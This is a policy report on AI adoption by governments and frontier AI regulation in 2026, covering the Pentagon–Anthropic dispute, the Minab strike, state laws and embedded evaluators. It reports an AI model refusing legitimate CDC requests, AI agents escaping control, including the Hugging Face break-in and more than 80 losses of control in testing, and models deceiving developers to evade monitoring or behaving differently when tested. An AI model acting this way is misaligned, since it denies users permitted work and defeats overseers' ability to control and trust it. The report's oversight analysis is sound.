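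President Trump's memorandum of 5 June, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), restored some of what the January strategy left out. It requires military and intelligence agencies to use reliable and controllable AI, test it, hold commanders responsible for its lawful use, and review their guidance every year. However, agencies had the same 120 days, until 3 October, to speed up purchasing and to submit standard testing methods, and the memorandum doesn't require them to wait for the tests before buying.

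In *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), the privacy group EPIC accuses the memorandum of paying lip service to civil liberties. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, thinks its rules on responsibility are much like the Biden administration's but questions how well the current administration will carry them out. Fudan University's *From Industry Deregulation to Security Integration* (2026), which quotes Horowitz, predicts that other countries will adopt AI faster if the United States does.

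### The dispute with Anthropic

NSPM-11 forbids agencies to depend on AI that a company could disable, degrade or materially change without the government's approval. It also requires them to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, with exceptions of up to a year. Any army would want to know that a supplier cannot switch off its software during a battle, but the first rule also reflects a dispute that began the previous autumn.

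American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The Pentagon spent 18 months vetting Anthropic for a top-secret clearance and in July 2025 awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million. Throughout this period, the terms of use prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) recounts that the Pentagon then asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two.

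Anthropic argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough to fight autonomously, given how serious a mistake would be. It also thought that existing law had not anticipated the surveillance that AI makes possible. It offered to help the department move to another supplier.

The department replied that elected leaders and the military, not private companies, should decide how to fight within the law. According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders said in December that officials would have to call them in real time to get an exception. Nobody would want to make that call during an attack. Claude had also refused some legitimate requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025, although the CDC was using the ordinary commercial version and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem.

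Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. At 3:47 p.m. that day, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth then announced he was designating the company a supply chain risk and barred military contractors from doing any business with it.

Two courts have since reached different results:

- On 27 August the California court ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. It found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism. Officials conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, and Anthropic showed that it could not access or alter a model once the department had deployed it.
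- On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld a separate designation under another law, by two votes to one. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes its view that the department "reasonably feared" Anthropic might design Claude to refuse tasks the department considered authorised.

The rulings conflict less than they seem to. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) says that the appeals court did not require malice and found it enough that Anthropic trains the model and could in theory influence it through updates. Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The government opposed a rehearing on 18 November, but Morse thinks the court will probably grant one (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

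Each side could reasonably refuse the other's terms, since a buyer can choose another supplier and a supplier can decline to sell. But the government's decision to go much further than changing suppliers looks poorly prepared. The four-page memorandum justifying it was dated after two of the three actions it was meant to support, and the record in the California case does not show what milder measures officials considered. On 4 March, a day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael told Anthropic by email that the two sides were "very close" to a contract.

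The department could also have relied more on testing. It and its cloud providers test each new Claude model before use, and the California court noted that the record contained no explanation of why these tests would miss hidden biases. They might miss them because models can behave differently when tested, but that concern applies to every supplier.

Competition between suppliers weakened Anthropic's position, because a buyer that can replace a cautious supplier the same day has little need to ask whether the supplier's warning is correct. Hegseth told the company that the department had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns, and OpenAI announced a Pentagon deal within hours of the ban. OpenAI later amended that deal and said it now prohibited domestic surveillance, though the Center for AI Safety's *Department of War, Anthropic, and National Security* reports that sceptics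 found the wording vague enough to allow it.

### AI in the war on Iran

The day after the ban, the United States began bombing Iran and hit more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. According to *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026), senior officials have said that the Maven Smart System, software built by the data company Palantir, helped to identify priority targets and choose weapons. Maven combines satellite images, drone video and other intelligence on one map. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands American forces in the region, said in a statement carried by RTÉ that AI cut some work from hours or days to seconds, and that people made every final decision to strike.

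The evidence for Claude's part in the war comes from press reports. The News International's *Anthropic’s AI tool Claude central to US campaign in Iran* (2026) reprints the main one, from The Washington Post. CSIS describes how a language model can add to Maven, such as by answering analysts' questions and finding patterns among thousands of detections, but much of its account comes from demonstrations and Palantir's own documents.

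On the first day, two American missiles hit a primary school in the town of Minab, killing more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. The United States has not publicly accepted responsibility, and the Pentagon has not released its investigation. Unnamed officials who took part in the investigation told the Los Angeles Times that outdated intelligence, a rushed schedule, staff cuts and too much reliance on AI had all contributed (*Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school*, 2026).

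The school stood on land that was once part of a military compound. By 2019 an analyst had noticed changes at the site but recorded them in a system not linked to the main targeting database, according to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*. Some staff reportedly expected Maven to catch such outdated intelligence. Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* adds that nobody from the teams responsible for reducing civilian harm had reviewed the site, and that Palantir denies its software was at fault. No published evidence shows that AI chose the school by itself or that Claude was involved.

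The original error could have happened without AI. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people, because intelligence officers had relied on outdated maps and databases. If the officials' account of Minab is right, AI contributed less directly, by letting planners prepare targets faster than people could check them and by giving staff a reason to believe the targets were being checked some other way.

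More checking was probably feasible. Spending half an hour on each of 1,000 targets to look for signs of civilian use would have taken 500 hours, or one eight-hour shift for about 63 people. Palantir has since added a feature that rechecks the intelligence behind a target, and it has reportedly already found some anomalies.

Nobody can yet measure whether AI has made military strikes more or less accurate. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) reports that an American military spokesperson said there was "no way of knowing" whether particular strikes had used it. Without a record of which strikes used AI, the Pentagon cannot compare mistakes made with it to those made without it.

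### Civilian agencies

Rivalry with China cannot explain one of the best-documented cases of a government rushing to adopt AI. In February 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to review their contracts for savings within 30 days. At the Department of Veterans Affairs, which runs hospitals for veterans, a software engineer named Sahil Lavingia wrote a tool that used AI models to identify contracts the department could do without. Lavingia worked for DOGE, the government's cost-cutting team, and had no background in health care.

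The news organisation ProPublica obtained the code and published its findings in June 2025. The tool marked more than 2,000 contracts as "munchable". It gave the models only about the first 10,000 characters of each contract. The models misread more than 1,000 contracts as worth $34 million each, though some were worth as little as $35,000. ProPublica identified at least two dozen flagged contracts that the department had since cancelled, including one to maintain a gene-sequencing device used in cancer research.

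The department said its staff had reviewed the contracts before cancelling any, and Lavingia agreed that nobody should act on the code's output alone. Human review may have prevented many mistakes. But testing the code on 100 contracts that staff already understood would have exposed the false values within a day or two, before any reviewer saw the list.

Agencies can stop using AI just as hastily. When Trump banned Anthropic's products on a Friday, the General Services Administration and the Office of Personnel Management cut off access the same day. On Monday the Department of Health and Human Services told employees to find out what depended on Claude and look for alternatives. A careful agency would find out what depended on a product before cutting off access, unless it had evidence of immediate danger. The California court found no urgency that justified denying the company a hearing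 first.

Public audits suggest that adoption is growing faster than agencies' ability to manage it. In July 2025 the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) reported that 11 federal agencies had listed 571 uses of AI in 2023 and 1,110 in 2024. Their uses of generative AI rose from 32 to 282. These counts do not show how many of the projects worked. Officials told the GAO that they struggled to comply with existing federal policies and to keep their own rules up to date.

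Even a large trial can mislead if it measures the wrong thing. In late 2024 the British government gave Microsoft's Copilot assistant to 20,000 officials, who estimated that it saved them 26 minutes a day. The Department for Business and Trade evaluated its own users more closely. It found that they wrote emails and summaries faster but analysed spreadsheets more slowly and less accurately, and it found no robust evidence that productivity had improved.

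### An adoption that worked, and the cost of waiting

A trial in Sweden's public breast-screening service is a good example of how to test AI. Normally, two radiologists read every scan. In a trial that began in 2021, researchers led by Kristina Lång of Lund University randomly assigned about 106,000 women to either this method or one that used AI. In the AI group, software first scored each scan's risk, then one radiologist read the low-risk scans and two read the high-risk ones.

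With AI, screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women instead of 5.0, with almost the same rate of false alarms, and radiologists had 44% fewer readings to do. The researchers also followed the women for two years to count cancers that appeared between screenings, because the first scan may have missed them. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the group without AI, so the service had good evidence that the lighter workload had not made screening less safe.

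The trial steps were slow, but half the women had AI-supported screening from the start, and the researchers published a first safety analysis in 2023, more than two years before the final results. A service that screens 100,000 women a year and waits one more year to adopt the method would find about 140 fewer cancers at screening. Some of those would be found later at a more advanced stage, while others might never have caused harm.

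Slow adoption has drawbacks in defence too. During the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, American drones recorded some video that no analyst watched. Maven's first director estimated that analysts spent 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of an Iraq war targeting unit that used more than 2,000. The comparison doesn't measure how often either group chose the wrong target, but an army could assign some of the people it saves to check for such mistakes.

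In Britain, the National Audit Office found that 37% of the 87 public bodies it surveyed in 2023 had deployed AI, usually for only one or two purposes. About 70% said a lack of skills was holding them back. Hiring and training would shorten this kind of delay without removing any tests. The Pentagon's 18 months of vetting are harder to judge. Leading models' time horizons would grow about 18-fold in that period at METR's estimated rate, but the clearance covered the company, so the department did not have to repeat the process for each new model.

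The right amount of testing also depends on whether officials can reverse a mistake. The Department of Veterans Affairs can reinstate a contract, although a research project may lose months in the meantime. The January strategy recommends that the military learn from its errors in the field. That does little harm when the software drafts reports, but when it helps choose targets, other people may die before the military learns from its mistakes.

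## Ways to make better decisions at speed

Sweden's breast-screening service could spend years testing AI before relying on it. A company deciding whether to release a model, or a government deciding whether to let it, may have only weeks. Five kinds of measures could help them decide well in that time:

| Measure | Cause of bad decisions it acts on | Does it need trust between rivals? |
|---|---|---|
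| Laws that hold companies to their own frameworks | A company can break a promise without penalty | No |
| Evaluators inside the company | Outsiders cannot see the evidence | No, but each company must trust the evaluator |
| Coordinated slowing | A company that slows down alone loses ground | Yes, unless somebody can verify compliance |
| Rules written to adapt | Legislators take years to change a rule | No |
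| Forecasting, dissent and AI-assisted analysis | Decision makers misjudge evidence or do not hear objections | No |

### Laws that hold companies to their own frameworks

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, requires a frontier developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a safety framework and follow it, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The law does not specify how safe a model must be. The framework must cover ten subjects, including capability thresholds, the security of model weights and the use of outside evaluators. The developer can change the framework at any time but must publish the new version and the reasons for the change within 30 days. The developer must also send the state's emergency office regular summaries of the risks from models it uses internally.

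New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties and takes effect on 1 January 2027. Mondaq's *California's New Regulations For Developers Of Frontier AI Models* and National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* give the two states' penalties. In the EU, developers can show that they comply with the AI Act by signing and following a voluntary code of practice.

| | California | New York | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
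| Usual deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide turnover |
| Fines possible from | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2026 |

Under these laws, a company that breaks its own framework risks a fine as well as its reputation, which makes it a little harder to abandon a promise when it becomes inconvenient. Rivals do not have to trust each other to keep their promises, because the state can punish each company that breaks its own. But the American fines are small. For a company with annual sales of $50 billion, a $3 million fine equals about half an hour of sales.

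California's definition of an incident also has a large gap. Loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, so a break-in like the one at Hugging Face would not count under that clause if nobody was hurt. Another clause covers models that deceive their developer to get around its monitoring, but only if the deception clearly raises the risk of a catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. The EU code is stricter and gives developers five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. Hindustan Times' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* reports that companies have often disclosed breakouts weeks or months late, sometimes only after independent researchers discovered them.

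California has not announced a penalty for the first alleged violation of SB 53, which involved GPT-5.3-Codex. The state sued OpenAI on 16 November over the Hugging Face attack on two claims, unfair competition and public nuisance. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI told the state it had lost control of AI agents more than 80 times during testing. The state wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, or only $200,000 per defendant if a court counted 80 incidents once each. It is also asking for a court order requiring safer model testing, which would matter far more than the fines.

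No court has ruled on the case. In a statement carried by CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, OpenAI said the suit appears to single it out for a problem every major lab has identified. The case supports Bennett Moses's argument that existing law may already cover new conduct. But the state sued four months after the attack, and its lawyers still lack information. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), the attorney general's office says OpenAI has not answered its detailed questions.

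A law that punishes companies for breaking their own rules gives them a reason to write modest or vague ones. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, the watchdog that accused OpenAI over GPT-5.3-Codex, told Nolan that SB 53 basically requires a company to adopt a plan of its choice and be honest about it. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate framework for its legal duties and said its main safety framework also includes practices that go beyond them. If courts treat only the legal document as binding, companies can keep their most ambitious promises unenforceable by leaving them out of it. Illinois will require independent audits from the start of 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. Auditors can check whether a company follows its framework, but a company with a weak framework could still pass.

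### Evaluators inside the company

On 12 September Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators ongoing, "employee-like" access, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to safety, so it wants evaluators to see the evidence and publish their conclusions. Six employees of METR, an outside evaluator, now have Anthropic laptops and office space at the company. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* gives the terms of their access.

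OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November. The company chose METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as its assessors. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes the terms for each, and Apollo's are the most detailed.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Risks, incidents and company practices | Whether models could secretly work against their developers |
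| Access to staff | Employees may talk to METR as they would to a colleague | Pre-approved employees; OpenAI must be involved before others say anything substantial |
| Off limits | Customer data, legally privileged material, model architecture | Internal Slack messages, and whatever OpenAI withholds for security, technical or commercial reasons |
| Can the company veto a report? | No | No, but Apollo needs OpenAI's confirmation, or its own proof, to publish what employees say |
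| Redactions | Narrow categories set in advance; METR may dispute them publicly | Confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable; Apollo may explain their effect |

OpenAI's terms are narrower, mainly because the company and each assessor agree on a subject in advance. METR will study misbehaviour in one large training run, and Transluce has six weeks to examine OpenAI's alignment tests. Goodfire will help monitor training and report mainly to OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz points out that none of the four assessors will check whether OpenAI keeps its safety commitments.

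In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said conversations with employees help evaluators find their blind spots. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such evaluations, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement. The three safety researchers it fired in October see the terms as a retreat from Altman's promise.

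Some evidence suggests that outside reviewers will contradict a company that gives them confidential material. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the report did not adequately support Anthropic's argument that its models posed very little risk of catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) expected Anthropic to revise the public version as a result. The review may have improved the company's reasoning, but METR published it in May, about three months after Anthropic had released the model concerned, which was too late to affect that release.

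Rivals can also share information with an evaluator that they would not share with each other. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might act against their developers. All four companies took part, and METR could compare them without any of them seeing the others' secrets.

The companies worry that evaluators could carry those secrets to a competitor. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that the METR team at Anthropic works separately even from METR colleagues on other Anthropic projects. According to The Indian Express's *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, negotiators also discussed barring evaluators from working inside two companies at once. Such rules protect secrets, but they make it harder for any one evaluator to notice that a rival has solved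 the same problem better.

Evaluators may also depend too much on the company's goodwill. Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters (carried by The Indian Express) that on 5 October Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control over evaluators' reports. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and ten days later it publicly gave up any veto over METR's reports. It still has to approve reports by evaluators with its lowest level of access, such as the biosecurity group SecureBio. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic is also paying the consultancy Accenture to evaluate it, although it says pooled or government funding would be better. Credit rating agencies have the same conflict of interest, which a regulator could reduce by choosing the evaluator and charging the company.

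The law does not yet specify how much evaluators may see. The EU code calls for "appropriate" access without defining the term, and evaluators often get little information or time (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026).

Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to the way regulators place examiners inside large banks, though it admits the parallel is imperfect. Bank examiners work for a government that can punish the bank, but METR works at Anthropic's invitation and cannot stop a release. Even examiners with legal power may fail to act on what they know. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, it had 31 unresolved findings from its supervisors, roughly three times as many as similar banks.

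### Slowing down together

An evaluator can tell the public that a company is moving too fast, but the company may still fear losing to its rivals if it slows down. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier developers, including Amodei and OpenAI's Pachocki, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing down, because each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. They did not ask any company to slow down yet.

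Amodei proposed a fuller plan in September. Companies would first let in evaluators, which each can do without the others. The leading developers would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with help from the US and other democratic governments. Finally, these governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* lists the possible agreements, starting with the one Amodei considers most feasible:

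- a ban on narrow, obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons
- testing before release, possibly through a global standards body
- a speed limit on AI that improves itself
- a substantial limit on the overall pace of development, or even a pause

Amodei argues that a speed limit would give up "relatively little strategic advantage". Suppose one country is six months ahead. If both countries halve their speed, the rival needs a year instead of six months to reach the leader's present level, which gives the leader more time to repair its defences. But if the leader slows down alone, or the rival secretly continues at full speed, the rival catches up in a year. Inspectors would therefore have to detect cheating within months.

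Companies want a neutral, government-backed body to verify a slowdown, according to experts interviewed for *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026). Inspectors could count chips and measure electricity in large data centres, but would find it much harder to detect a better training method. Limits on weapons have had the same difficulty. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union froze their numbers of missile launchers but not of warheads, and both then put more warheads on each missile. A limit on computing power alone might similarly push developers to get more out of each chip.

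No international body is ready to carry out such inspections. Velasco, Schuler and colleagues note in *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (2026) that the main series of AI summits still relies on informal structures and an ad hoc secretariat. Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute told the Associated Press, in the story carried by the Los Angeles Times, that cooperation on the necessary scale is "highly unrealistic" at present. She suggested that governments hold developers responsible for risks and limit their access to electricity and water. A government could do this without an agreement between companies, but only in its own territory.

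Scientists have coordinated a pause before. In 1974 a group of leading biologists asked colleagues around the world to postpone certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. Researchers largely complied until scientists agreed on safety rules at a conference at Asilomar, California, in February 1975. Biologists wanted to publish first, but their field had no trillion-dollar companies and was not part of a contest between governments, so the precedent shows only that a pause can work in favourable conditions.

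Competition law is another obstacle. An agreement between rivals to produce less is usually illegal because it lets them raise prices, so Amodei wants the US government to grant waivers. Altman says OpenAI can start work on safety without a waiver. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, objects that a small group of companies from one country would set the rules for everyone "behind an antitrust waiver".

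Gomez's suspicion is reasonable, but it applies to some rules more than others. Requiring expensive tests of every developer would favour the largest companies. Limiting how fast the most advanced models may improve would restrict the leaders first and give companies like Cohere time to catch up. To prevent abuse, the government could write the limits itself, publish them, and grant a waiver that doesn't cover discussions of prices or customers.

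### Rules written to adapt

A legislature can save time by deciding in advance what will happen when a measurement reaches a certain level. American stock exchanges, for example, stop trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 share index falls 7% in a day. This happened four times in March 2020, and nobody had to meet first to decide whether to stop trading. OpenAI's Critical threshold for cyberattacks served a similar purpose in August, when the company delayed Astra.

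People may also rush to act before a trigger takes effect. When China introduced trading halts in January 2016, investors hurried to sell before trading stopped, and the regulator suspended the system within a week. A developer could likewise hurry to release a model before it reached a threshold.

Triggers also fail if they measure the wrong thing. New York's law has the same threshold of 10^26 computing operations as California's, so a model trained with less falls outside both laws, however capable it is. California reviews its threshold every year, but the review can lead only to recommendations, and any change needs the legislature's approval. In the EU, by contrast, the European Commission can change the AI Act's computing threshold without a new law.

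An expiry date forces someone to look at a rule again. New York does this on a small scale by requiring large AI developers to renew their disclosure statements at least every two years. When a whole law has an expiry date, legislators have to vote on it again, but they may not review it seriously. After the attacks of September 2001, the US Congress set 16 surveillance powers to expire at the end of 2005. It extended them briefly, then made 14 of them permanent.

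Legislators can also delegate the details to an agency. American drug law lets officials ban a new drug temporarily, for up to two years with a possible one-year extension, before they complete the usual scientific review. In 2018 they used this power to ban all substances closely related to the opioid fentanyl, because dealers kept altering the molecule to escape the existing bans. Officials could respond faster than Congress, but repeated extensions kept the temporary ban in place for more than seven years, until Congress made it permanent in 2025.

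New York has given a new state office the power to make rules on AI, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*. California's emergency office can let AI developers follow federal reporting rules instead of the state's if the federal rules are at least as strict, but must withdraw that permission if they no longer are. Such powers work best when the law specifies what evidence officials need and lets companies quickly challenge their decisions. In June, by contrast, officials used a fast power to suspend Fable 5 without an agreed process for judging the danger.

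### Better judgement inside institutions

A company or agency can improve its own judgement without waiting for a rival or a legislature. Scoring its forecasts is an inexpensive way to start. A common measure, the Brier score, is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not. Scores range from 0 (best) to 1 (worst), and always forecasting 50% earns 0.25. Superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of a gold-level result at the 2025 mathematical olympiad. AI achieved one, so their forecast scores (1 − 0.023)², or about 0.95.

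Training helps people forecast somewhat better. From 2011, American intelligence agencies funded tournaments in which volunteers forecast world events. Less than an hour of instruction improved the volunteers' scores by 6% to 11%. That is a useful gain from so little training, but far too small to correct errors as large as those in forecasts about AI. Stephanie Chan, a researcher at Google who signed *Pacing the Frontier*, wrote that the pace of AI had repeatedly surprised her, even though she kept updating her predictions.

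An institution that has recorded such errors could plan for faster progress than its experts expect. It would have to keep separate records for different kinds of questions, because experts can err in opposite directions, as they did about AI in biology.

Forecasts are of little use if staff are afraid to object to a decision. Surgery offers some of the best evidence on making it easier to speak up. In 2007 and 2008, eight hospitals around the world introduced a short checklist that made surgical teams pause, introduce themselves and discuss possible problems before operating. Deaths fell from 1.5% of patients to 0.8%. After Ontario made hospitals adopt such checklists, deaths in 101 of them fell only from 0.71% to 0.65%, which could have been chance. The eight-hospital study had no comparison group and may have overstated the benefit. Staff in Ontario may also have filled in the checklist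 without having the discussion.

AI companies could have the same problem with their policies on dissent. In January 2026 OpenAI expanded its policy for raising concerns, and AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) called it the most comprehensive at any frontier developer. Nine months later, the three safety researchers OpenAI fired feared that the company's statements about them had discouraged open disagreement. To learn more about whether its policy works, a company could ask each reviewer to write down the best argument against a release and the chance of a serious accident, before executives give their opinion. It could then check which warnings came true.

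AI can help people judge evidence too. In an experiment with 991 people, Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues found that those who used an advanced AI assistant made forecasts 24% to 28% more accurate than those of a comparison group, whose weaker assistant gave no forecasts. The researchers told one of the advanced assistants to be overconfident and to ignore how often similar events happen, but it still helped. So people may have benefited partly from discussing the question, whatever the quality of the advice.

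Investigating an accident is harder. Three outside researchers who studied the Hugging Face break-in had only six days on site, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material that they left a lot of the analysis to AI agents, which they considered much less reliable than human researchers. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident, hard to understand or missing key details.

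Before investigators rely on AI agents to search records for misbehaviour, they can measure how much the agents miss. They could hide 100 known cases among the records and count how many the agents find. If the agents find 80, they probably miss about a fifth of similar cases, and people need to read a sample of the records the agents marked as harmless. The estimate holds only if the hidden cases resemble the real ones, so it doesn't cover kinds of misbehaviour that no one has seen before.
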